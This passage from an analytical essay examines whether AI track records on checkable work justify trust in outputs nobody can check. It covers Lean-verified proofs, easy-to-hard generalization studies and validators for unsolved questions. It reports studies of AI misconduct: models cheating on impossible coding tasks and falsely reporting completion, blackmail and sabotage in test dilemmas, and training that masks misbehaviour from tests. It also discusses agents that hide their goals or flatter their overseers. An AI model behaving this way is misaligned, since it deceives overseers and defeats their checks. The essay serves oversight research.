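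In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed the release and recorded the formalization status and dependencies of the results he selected. Readers can use such a record to find the uncertified theorems that support the most other work and check those first. Xie did not compile any of the Lean proofs himself.

### Records with a known number of attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with AI results in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Kallel and El Louadi criticised OpenAI's August release on the same grounds, because it gave the cost per problem but not the number of problems attempted. The October release was better in this respect, with 372 results from about 4,000 attempts, a rate of 9.3%. Counting only the roughly 156 certified results, the rate is 3.9%.

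Several other projects have also reported how many problems they tried:

| Project | Problems tried | Reported successes | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | Lean for about 42%, various checks for the rest |
| Aletheia | 700 | 13 | an AI filter, then experts |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal statements | 9 | Lean |
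| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7, counting any of four systems | expert referees |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 68 conjectures | 2 | Lean |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the problems, budgets and standards differ. Even a single rate can be misleading. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, worked on 700 problems from the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open on a website. Its 13 correct answers amount to 1.9% of the 700. That figure is too high as a measure of new solutions, because in eight of the 13 cases Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. It may also undercount correct answers, because an AI filter screened Aletheia's answers before experts saw them and could have rejected some that were correct.

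Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a system on every Erdős statement that volunteers had put into Lean by then. Lean confirmed all nine of its proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved. Some of the nine statements were parts or variants of problems. One problem used "density", which has several meanings in mathematics. The system settled the problem for two of those meanings, but it remains open for a third.

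First Proof uses expert referees, so it can include problems that are hard to formalize. Its organisers choose research problems that mathematicians have already solved but whose solutions are unpublished. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI submitted proofs for all ten problems. *OpenAI's Our First Proof submissions (2026)* reports that at least five were probably correct, and that the company had believed a sixth was correct until outside experts found otherwise. If the five were right and the other four were unresolved, between 50% and 90% of the submissions were correct. For some problems, OpenAI had also chosen the best of several attempts, so even a final count would not measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

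The organisers ran the second round themselves. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade, but each system's own pass rate may be much lower than this combined 70%. Referees judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness.

FrontierMath Erdős tests AI models on a fixed list of problems with a strict check. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, selected 65 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. These became 68 conjectures in Lean. Volunteers had already formalized 50 of them, and AI wrote the other 18 statements, which Bloom reviewed. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and could succeed by proving or disproving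 it. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the others resolved none.

GPT-6 Astra resolved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Adamczewski and Bloom report them separately.

This record may understate what the models can do, because a model that finds a correct argument but cannot formalize it within the budget gets no credit. The 3% figure is also specific to those models and that budget. Judging by their titles, at least five problems in OpenAI's October release match conjectures on Bloom's list that none of the tested models had resolved. One concerns how many points a network with every pair linked needs before every two-colouring of its links contains a high-dimensional cube in a single colour. Because Bloom fixed the list in advance, mathematicians can count how many of the 68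 any later system resolves, without relying on its developer's choice of problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* likewise argues for a fixed set of problems as a "denominator" for AI results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, along with a Lean version about 17 million lines long. The proof has passed a stricter check than most ordinary chatbot answers receive, which makes it a strong counterexample to the idea that the hardest outputs are the least checked.

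No one could check a proof of that length by reading it. Just looking at every line would take about 590 days, at one line per second for eight hours a day. The kernel checks the proof, and people need to confirm only that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, all points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

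OpenAI's October result was a step in the same direction, showing that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the written theorem. The same definition also makes the Riemann hypothesis easy to state in Lean.

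The problem's fame probably helped too. People have more reason to formalize a celebrated result than a minor one, so coverage may be highest for the most important outputs. The gap would then be among moderately important results in fields that Mathlib covers poorly, and an overall comparison of "easy" and "hard" results would hide it. The hypothesis was extraordinarily hard to prove, but unlike many hard questions outside mathematics, it can be stated precisely in a few lines.

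### What machine checking leaves to people

Kallel and El Louadi argue that checking whether a proof is valid takes almost no effort with Lean, but people still have to decide whether the statement is the right one. Their evidence comes mainly from the ten results that OpenAI released in August. The Lean proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, so the kernel checks 379 times as much text as people have to read. But the statements contain 218 definitions written for the release instead of taken from Mathlib. Checking each one requires a reader who knows both the subject and Lean, and OpenAI's records list AI agents as the reviewers.

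One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether an algebra built from a certain kind of group determines the group. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in OpenAI's proof lack a property the conjecture requires. The dispute was still going on four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that certificates did not settle it and may have prolonged it.

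Their own account supports a narrower conclusion. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has confirmed that the groups have the property, and the critic's objection fails. People still have to check whether the other definitions are right. Kallel and El Louadi note, for example, that the formal definition of another property considers only some of the spaces on which a group can act, and a specialist must decide whether this matters. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also distinguishes Lean's check of a derivation from the human task of establishing what the statement means.

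The argument over machine proofs began long before AI could write them. Kallel and El Louadi recount that in 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that theorems become trustworthy through a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use them, and that long mechanical proofs would not go through this process because nobody reads them. On validity, the Riemann hypothesis counts heavily against that view, because the kernel's check of 17 million lines is more reliable than any number of human readers could be. Kallel and El Louadi also accept that mechanical checking works.

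The older argument is stronger when applied to statements and to understanding. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line will often notice an odd definition, and people lose this incidental check when they leave the proof to a program. Readers also find ideas that a certificate does not supply. While trying to understand GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the first problem on the Erdős list, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski are confident that the Lean proofs are correct but say that mathematicians have not yet digested them properly.

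Kallel and El Louadi argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that no program could ever take over the job of reviewing whether a formal statement matches the informal question behind it. To compare the two mechanically, someone would first have to formalize the question, and that formalization would also need review. The argument shows that nobody can formally prove that a statement means what its author intended. But specialists who compare the two don't produce a formal proof either. People rely on them because they are usually right, and an AI reviewer could earn trust in the same way. However, its record would consist of statements whose meaning people had already settled, so the unfamiliar definitions that most need a second reader would be the least represented.

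## Does accuracy on tasks people can grade carry over to harder ones?

A mathematician can sometimes use Lean to check a proof that nobody could read. Most hard questions have no such check, so people judge a system's answers to them partly by how well it does on easier questions. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when performance on tasks that people can label reliably carries over to tasks that they find hard to label.

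Most experiments on this question train a model on easy tasks and then measure how much it improves on hard ones. Interpreting a track record is a slightly different problem, because it requires knowing whether a high score on easy tasks predicts a high score on hard ones. A model could learn everything it can from easy examples and still get most hard questions wrong.

### Early experiments

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models, AI models that pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. Developers use these choices to train other models. If even experts cannot judge responses to the hardest instructions, developers might train a reward model only on examples that people can judge with confidence, and hope that it is also accurate on the harder ones.

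The researchers built 69 pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair for training and the other for testing. Many results were encouraging. After training on easy visual puzzles, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B judged answers to much harder puzzles with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on Python programming tasks, it scored 84% on questions about American history.

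Other tests showed that the model had not learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction. In one, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a reward for doing it, such as $100 for answering in capital letters. The model often preferred the response that broke the instruction. Its average accuracy across all the test sets was 66%, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that always picks the response whose wording is more predictable. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the model was using predictability itself, and suspect that it favoured responses resembling ordinary internet text. On ordinary examples such responses are usually also the better ones, so a good score on those examples could not reveal the problem.

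The researchers kept 15 pairs for their benchmark on which standard training had worked badly. The best of the seven methods they tried scored close to chance or below on six of the 15. Because they chose the pairs for their difficulty, this proportion doesn't estimate how often generalization fails.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They defined difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on people, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college courses. In the main experiment, Llama-2-70b saw eight or ten solved examples and then answered hard questions. The researchers compared the benefit of easy examples with the benefit of hard ones:

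**supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)**

A value of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. Results were usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could be the better choice, because people make more mistakes when they label hard ones. In one test, training on easy questions was better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

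Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had from its original training. If so, the result depends on the model having that knowledge, which is less certain for questions nobody has answered.

A high recovery figure also does not imply high accuracy. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 59% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones. The easy examples recover 90% of the gap, but 41% of the model's answers are still wrong. In the real experiments, easy training data was useful, but accuracy fell as questions got harder on all seven measures, so a model's score on easy questions would have overstated its accuracy on hard ones.

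Recovery also fell as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ignored human opinions of difficulty and used the results of more than 4,000 AI models on each of six sets of questions. They estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

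**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is two units harder, the chance falls to 12%.

One study sorted each of several question sets into ten equal groups by difficulty. For each group, it trained seven models on that group alone and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than before training. On a set of questions from many academic subjects, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but not reliably with the harder half.

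The two papers' results differ partly because people and models find different questions hard. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of math problems and −0.08 in another. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, which may have had less left to gain from further training.

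Verification bias in a track record depends on how much the questions people find hard, and so struggle to check, overlap with the ones models find hard and are more likely to get wrong. The two kinds of difficulty are only weakly correlated, which suggests that the bias may be smaller than people would guess, but the falling accuracy that Hase and colleagues found suggests that it does not vanish.

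Predicting a model's accuracy on hard questions with the formula requires both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The model's graded answers to easy questions show its ability, but Kordi and colleagues could calculate the difficulty of the hard questions only from other models' graded answers to them. Their method therefore can't predict accuracy on questions that nobody can grade.

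### Larger problems and open-ended ones

In several experiments, "hard" means longer or more complex. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small model practised on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns and then solved some scrambled with four or five. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training systems on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and testing them on texts of two to four million. Such tasks are harder to do but not much harder to grade, since anyone can see whether a cube is solved, however many turns it needed.

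Training that helps a model solve larger problems of the same form may not help when the form changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested both cases with models trained on small planning problems. Nearly every training method also improved results on larger problems. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the gain was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage training method did help.

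Easy data alone can improve a model somewhat, but it may not be the best choice. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of 3.5% to 12.1% in mathematical reasoning from a method that needed only a small amount of easy labelled data. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained only on very easy or only on very hard math problems generally did worse than models trained on a broad mixture.

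Answers to open-ended requests are harder to grade because no answer key exists. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on competition math, using a program to check its final answers. They trained another on conversation, using a reward model to score its responses.

| Training | Math | Programming | Conversation, first test | Conversation, second test |
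|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math, with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The math practice carried over to programming, although it included almost no programming problems. It also improved conversation, but much less than practising conversation did. More checkable data may not close the gap. Another model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions but scored about the same on the two conversation tests as the copy that practised math.

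The conversation scores are weaker evidence than the others because an AI judge decided which responses were better. They measure preference, which the reward model had also learned to predict. The experiment therefore shows that models don't learn some of what people want from a conversation by training on checkable tasks, but it doesn't measure how often a model's answers to open-ended questions are wrong.

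Most of these experiments used small models. The seven that Kordi and colleagues trained had between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the effects may be larger or smaller in the leading systems of late 2026.

### Questions with no known answer

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives AI models questions that nobody seems to have answered. The researchers began with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted many views and votes, which left 33,916. AI models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively. Human reviewers chose 500 of the remaining 7,685. Some of these may be unsolved only because few people tried.

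With no answer key, the researchers built validators, which are procedures that use AI models to look for reasons to reject an answer. The main validator has three stages:

1. The model infers what question the answer seems to address, and compares it with the original question.
2. It looks for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats each check, and an answer goes on to the next stage only if every verdict is favourable.

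To measure how well this worked, Nie and colleagues needed questions that did have known answers. They used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that specialists wrote, and hid the answers from the validators. The published percentages for the main validator, which used OpenAI's o3 model, imply these counts for 496 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
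| Right answers | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 49 | 383 | 432 |
| All answers | 71 | 425 | 496 |

An answer the validator accepted had a 31% chance of being right, compared with 13% for answers in general. The validator was therefore useful for deciding what specialists should read, but most of what it accepted was wrong. Its verdicts were correct 82% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time.

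Nie and colleagues then tested whether the validators' accuracy carried over to Stack Exchange. They had set aside 30 questions that met the same criteria as the others but had known answers. The validators' accuracy followed much the same pattern on these as on the exam. This is some evidence of transfer, but the sample is small, and somebody had managed to answer these 30 questions, unlike the unsolved ones.

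Finally, the researchers applied the main validator to the 500 unsolved questions. It accepted at least one model's answer to 144 of them. Specialists and some of the people who had asked the questions checked answers to 91 of the 144 and confirmed ten, six of them in mathematics. The wrong answers commonly cited works that do not exist, an error the validator did not detect.

Ten out of 91 is 11%, far below the 31% on the exam. The gap may reflect which answers were checked rather than a failure of transfer. Nie and colleagues point out that the checked answers were disproportionately wrong, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The success rate for all 144 questions could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 had a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them did. That range includes the exam's 31%.

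The rate would also be lower if the validator worked as well as before but the models got fewer of the unsolved questions right, just as a positive medical test is less reliable when the disease is rare. On the exam, the validator accepted 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If it did the same on the unsolved questions, and only 4% of the models' answers were right, about 11% of the accepted answers would be right.

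The project's website still depends on people to confirm whether an answer is correct. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* lists ten questions as solved by models. It also shows that the validator accepted GPT-5's answers to 88 questions and that people have confirmed none of them, which could reflect a shortage of reviewers as well as wrong answers. UQ's *DeepSeek R1*, the page for another model, labels at least one accepted answer "Needs Human Verification". None of the nine systems listed is recent, so these totals are weak evidence of what current models could solve.

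### Testbeds

Clymer and colleagues propose studying gradable stand-ins for tasks that nobody can grade. They compare these testbeds to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers that engineers use to test aircraft parts before a flight. For example, researchers could train a reward model on simple math, then test how well it judges university problems to which the researchers know the answers. If a training method works across many such gaps, they have some reason to expect it to work across the gap between what people can grade and what they cannot.

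A testbed tests a method, so its results can be evidence about a system whose hardest answers nobody can check. The weak point is the analogy between the testbed and those harder tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers cannot directly measure generalization to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. They have to predict it from stand-in tasks they can grade, and nobody can fully test that prediction.

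Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest two kinds of stand-in for difficult research. One is a task that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. Recchia and colleagues used tasks like this when they asked freelance workers to check GPT-4's answers about law and surgery. The other is a research problem that people solved after a model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised the solution, a possibility that Hase and colleagues could not rule out for their questions. However, a collection of solved problems leaves out every problem that people failed to solve.

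People can also grade some tasks that they do badly themselves. Clymer and colleagues suggest predicting the next word of a text, which language models already do better than people. Anyone can grade a prediction by looking at the next word. Such tests would show whether a method still works beyond human ability, but only on tasks where the answer can be observed or looked up.

Impossible tasks are useful because experimenters know beforehand that any reported success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. If a model behaved similarly on a hard task that might be possible, a reviewer who could not check the result might record it as a success.

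### Skill and conduct

Those tests measure what a model does with its abilities, and this conduct may carry over differently from skill. A model that can solve a hard problem may still misreport its work, and one that behaves well in familiar situations may not in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

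Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anyone who looked only at the test would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

Training on material less similar to the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas did, and led to better results in the audit. A good test score is stronger evidence of good conduct in general when the training did not resemble the test.

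Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The audits also have gaps. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. For conduct, the unchecked cases include an unknown number of situations that no tester has thought of.

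### Every measured "hard" task had an answer

Whenever researchers measured how much performance carried over, they had some way to grade the hard tasks:

| Hard task | Why it counted as hard | How the experimenters could grade it |
|---|---|---|
| College science questions | Beyond the school level of the training examples | Human answer keys |
| Questions that few AI models get right | Thousands of models' past results | The same kind of answer keys |
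| Rubik's Cubes with extra turns | More moves to a solution | The cube is solved or it is not |
| Validating answers to specialists' exam questions | Beyond most experts and models | Answers hidden from the validator |
| Dilemmas unlike those in training | Unfamiliar situations | Misbehaviour that auditors could recognise |

The experimenters hid the answers from the model but had them themselves. Hase and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. The UQ project used such questions, but its success rate covers only the answers that people managed to check.

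Research on whether accuracy carries over to harder tasks is itself open to verification bias, because researchers measure it where they can check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of ways to train models with less human labelling, finds that the evidence is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. It also warns against treating a model's agreement with itself as a substitute for a check. If a model makes the same mistake in every attempt, a majority vote among the attempts will confirm it.

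The hard tasks in these experiments had answers that experts could check but usually do not, because their time is expensive, so the experiments are most informative about answers of that kind. They suggest that much of what a model learns from easier work will carry over to such tasks, though with lower accuracy, and that predictions will be safer for tasks of similar difficulty and form. If a method fails to carry good judgment from school problems to university problems, people have little reason to rely on it for problems that nobody can grade.

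Success supports a weaker conclusion, because the buyer has to extrapolate from graded tasks to harder ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, accuracy fell from 98% on the easy answers to 85% on those that needed an expert. A buyer might assume another drop of 13 points, expect 72 of the 100 uncheckable answers to be right, and accept the system as meeting a 90% standard. Only 50 are right, and the buyer could not have discovered the mistake from the graded answers.

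## Do a superhuman system's hardest outputs resemble anything ever checked?

The buyer in the last example assumed that accuracy would fall as steadily among the uncheckable answers as it had among the checkable ones. Everyone who relies on a track record makes a similar assumption. It matters most with a superhuman system, one that outperforms the best human experts, because its most valuable outputs may be ones that no expert could produce or perhaps even judge.

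The argument for caution has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A track record supports trust in a new output only if that output resembles the checked ones in whatever causes errors.
2. Nobody has checked the system's hardest outputs.
3. Therefore nobody has observed whether the hardest outputs resemble the checked ones in this respect, and people who trust them because of the record are assuming that they do.

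A superhuman system's hardest outputs may all be correct, and it may be reasonable to assume they are, but the reasons have to come from something other than its record of checked successes.

The second premise is false for some outputs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be extremely hard to produce, but Lean could check a formal version of it. The argument therefore applies only to outputs that are hard both to produce and to check, such as a long-term strategy or a new theory of how minds work.

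Nobody has checked any outputs of the same kind as the hardest ones. When a new output is routine, people have already checked others of the same kind, and anyone who doubts that this one is typical can check it too. This difference answers the possible objection that the argument applies to every new output, since each is unchecked when someone first relies on it.

### Topic, process and causes of error

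A pocket calculator might keep only the last eight digits of any result. People test it on a thousand sums with small numbers, and every answer is right. Someone then adds 60,000,000 and 70,000,000, and the calculator shows 30,000,000. The new sum resembles the tests in that it is also an addition and the same circuits computed it. But none of the test sums had an answer longer than eight digits, so the tests could not have exposed this fault.

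Outputs on the same topic often resemble each other only superficially. Two questions about contract law may have little in common if a statute answers one and the other depends on how judges would treat a situation that has never arisen. Similarity in how the system produced the outputs is better evidence, because many errors come from the way a system works. Outputs on different topics can therefore share a cause of error. If a system makes mistakes in long division, its record in accounting is evidence about how reliable its chemistry is. As the calculator example shows, though, a process can be reliable until it meets a condition that the tests never included.

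How often each cause of error operates also matters. Suppose careless slips spoil 2% of a system's answers of every kind, and the system also has a 40% chance of inventing something false when a question goes beyond published knowledge. If only one in a hundred checked answers goes beyond published knowledge, but all the hardest questions do, the error rate will be about 2.4% in the record and about 41% on the hardest questions.

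### Forecasts that people can check later

Some outputs deserve a lot of trust even though nobody can check them yet. For example, people in 2000 could not check Goldman's forecast of an eclipse in 2130, but they could check earlier eclipse forecasts that astronomers had made by the same kind of calculation. The long wait prevents a check without making the forecast much more likely to be wrong, so the earlier successes are good evidence for it.

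Goldman also explains why some successes count for more than others. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question could easily be a lucky guess. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands, or engineers who find a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon, almost certainly did not guess.

Laypeople can then extend their trust to experts whose records they have never seen. Goldman argues that people trained by tested experts probably have similar knowledge and methods, although some experts teach better than others. This argument infers the trainees' competence from how they were trained, and long experience of how people learn supports the inference. People have much less experience of how a new AI model's errors differ from its predecessor's, so the older model's record is weaker evidence about the newer one.

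People may never be able to check some of the hardest outputs. If a government adopts an economic policy that an AI system recommended, people will see what happens next but not what would have happened under a different policy. The system could give such advice for decades without a record that shows whether the advice was good.

### Calibrating a detector with a stand-in

Physicists face a related problem when they build an instrument to detect something nobody has detected before. Einstein's theory predicts tiny disturbances called gravitational waves, and in 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed that large aluminium bars were picking them up about seven times a day. Six other experiments found none.

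The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985) and described a circle he called the experimenters' regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without already knowing what result it should give.

Calibration seems to solve this problem. A physicist can test a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, by checking whether it reproduces the known pattern for hydrogen. Nobody had a known gravitational wave to test detectors with, so Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars instead. They detected the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis missed pulses of this kind.

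Collins replied that calibration assumes "near identity of effect" between the stand-in and the unknown signal (quoted in Feiten's summary of the chapter, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*). An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the detector's bar, but a gravitational wave would act on the whole of it, so one researcher tried to calibrate a detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. In a later note on the chapter, Collins adds that Weber could have rejected this stand-in too, because the pull of a nearby moving object differs from a wave arriving from space. Collins thinks Weber weakened his own case by agreeing to calibrate at all.

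Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disagrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he argues that the critics had much more evidence than the pulses. They exchanged data and computer programs. They analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found no waves, and they searched for longer pulses in case the waves were not short. Weber had made a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches between recordings that had been made four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons, although they followed no formal rule.

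Collins denies having called the critics irrational. He found that physicists judged the experiments partly by things like the experimenter's reputation and the laboratory's size, and he inferred that no scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten points out that this does not follow, since people may use poor criteria even when better ones exist.

Collins is right that a stand-in cannot prove its own adequacy, but Franklin's account shows how physicists can find evidence that a stand-in is adequate. Each of the critics' further checks ruled out one way their detectors might have missed a real wave, so the critics could learn about the causes of error without ever having a confirmed wave to test.

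Sometimes physicists understand an instrument well enough to do without a stand-in. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) discusses the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, which physicists then believed carried light. They expected a pattern of light and dark bands to shift by 0.4 of a band, or about 20 divisions on their measuring screw. They recorded positions to a tenth of a division, so they could hardly have missed a shift of that size. An earlier version of the apparatus had been so sensitive that footsteps 100 metres away made the bands disappear, and Michelson had calculated that a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between its arms would move the bands three times as far as the expected effect. He and Morley dealt with the vibration and distortion by floating the new apparatus on mercury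 and lengthening the path of the light.

Testing an AI system on a solved problem, with the answer hidden from it, is a stand-in for testing it on unsolved ones. The substitution works well if anything that would make the system fail on an unsolved problem would also make it fail on the solved one. Weber's critics could list the ways their detectors might fail because they understood how an aluminium bar vibrates. Researchers understand much less about why a large AI model makes mistakes, so a similar list for an AI system is more likely to omit something important.

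### Grading the investigation instead of the answer

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) argues that AI systems could still earn trust on work that nobody can grade. Clymer, who was also first author of the reward-model study described earlier, focuses on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth doubt that developers can train AI systems to do this research well. If people cannot tell good research from bad, they will reward work that repeats their own mistakes. Clymer calls this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection.

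He proposes grading how an agent investigates a question. Graders would judge whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties, which they can do without knowing the right answer. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Developers would then test the method by withholding data from after 2020 and seeing whether the agents could forecast better than people and discover important results from those years.

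This proposal relies on resemblance of process, because good habits learned on questions about enrolment have to carry over to much harder ones. Clymer considers several reasons why they might not:

- The agents may lack the ability to do harder research. Clymer replies that agents whose abilities do not extend to complex tasks are not yet catastrophically dangerous. This answers a worry about safety, but it does not help someone who needs a correct answer.
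- The agents may be able to find the truth but not report it. An agent that has learned to make its reasoning look good might investigate the minimum wage brilliantly and then tell politicians what they want to hear. Clymer expects honesty to carry over if the agents start out about as earnest as human researchers and correct one another when they drift.
- Graders may pass on their political biases. Clymer suggests training agents to imitate the most reasonable people of every outlook, then letting them do research and debate. If the imitations are faithful, he argues, trusting them is at least as good as trusting people.
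- An agent may have a different goal altogether, such as winning approval. Clymer accepts that his method fails in this case, and says that researchers must first find a way to rule it out.

Clymer judges the agent against people, which makes the proposal more plausible than if it promised perfect advice. People already accept conclusions from human experts that nobody can fully check. If an agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as a good researcher, but less often, relying on the agent is an improvement.

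But the agent may make different kinds of mistakes. In the comments on Clymer's post, one critic argues that people have long experience of how human goals and judgment go wrong, whereas an AI system could go wrong in much stranger ways. Another commenter says the real concern is subtly wrong work that looks right, and reports that finding the mistakes in AI-written math and code can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replies that training would teach agents to find such mistakes, to the extent that people can identify them. This reply doesn't cover mistakes that people can't identify, which may be more common in the hardest outputs.

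Clymer also proposes training several agents under slightly different conditions and combining their advice. Whether their agreement is good evidence depends on how independent they are, as Goldman shows for human experts. The weight of one adviser's endorsement is:

**weight = chance of endorsing the claim if it is true ÷ chance of endorsing it if it is false**

Suppose each adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which gives an endorsement a weight of 2. A claim with a 50% chance of being true rises to 67% after one endorsement. If a second adviser judges independently and also endorses it, the combined weight is 4 and the chance rises to 80%. If the second adviser always copies the first, the chance stays at 67%, even after a hundred copies. Goldman shows that partial copying is no better if the second adviser is as likely to follow the first on false claims as on true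 ones. Agents that share most of their training may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar questions, in which case their agreement adds little.

### Empirical and conceptual research

How far trust must extend beyond checked work depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes between evaluating work by examining the output itself and evaluating it by examining the process that produced it. For example, someone can judge whether a physics textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. When people cannot judge the output well, they have to depend more on the process. For AI systems, Carlsmith treats this as a problem of understanding how behaviour generalizes from work people can judge well to work they cannot.

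Carlsmith expects the problem to be manageable for empirical research. A biologist who proposes an explanation can predict the result of a further experiment, and others can run it. Interpretation still takes judgment, but he thinks people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work. Much alignment research is similar, because researchers can run experiments on AI models.

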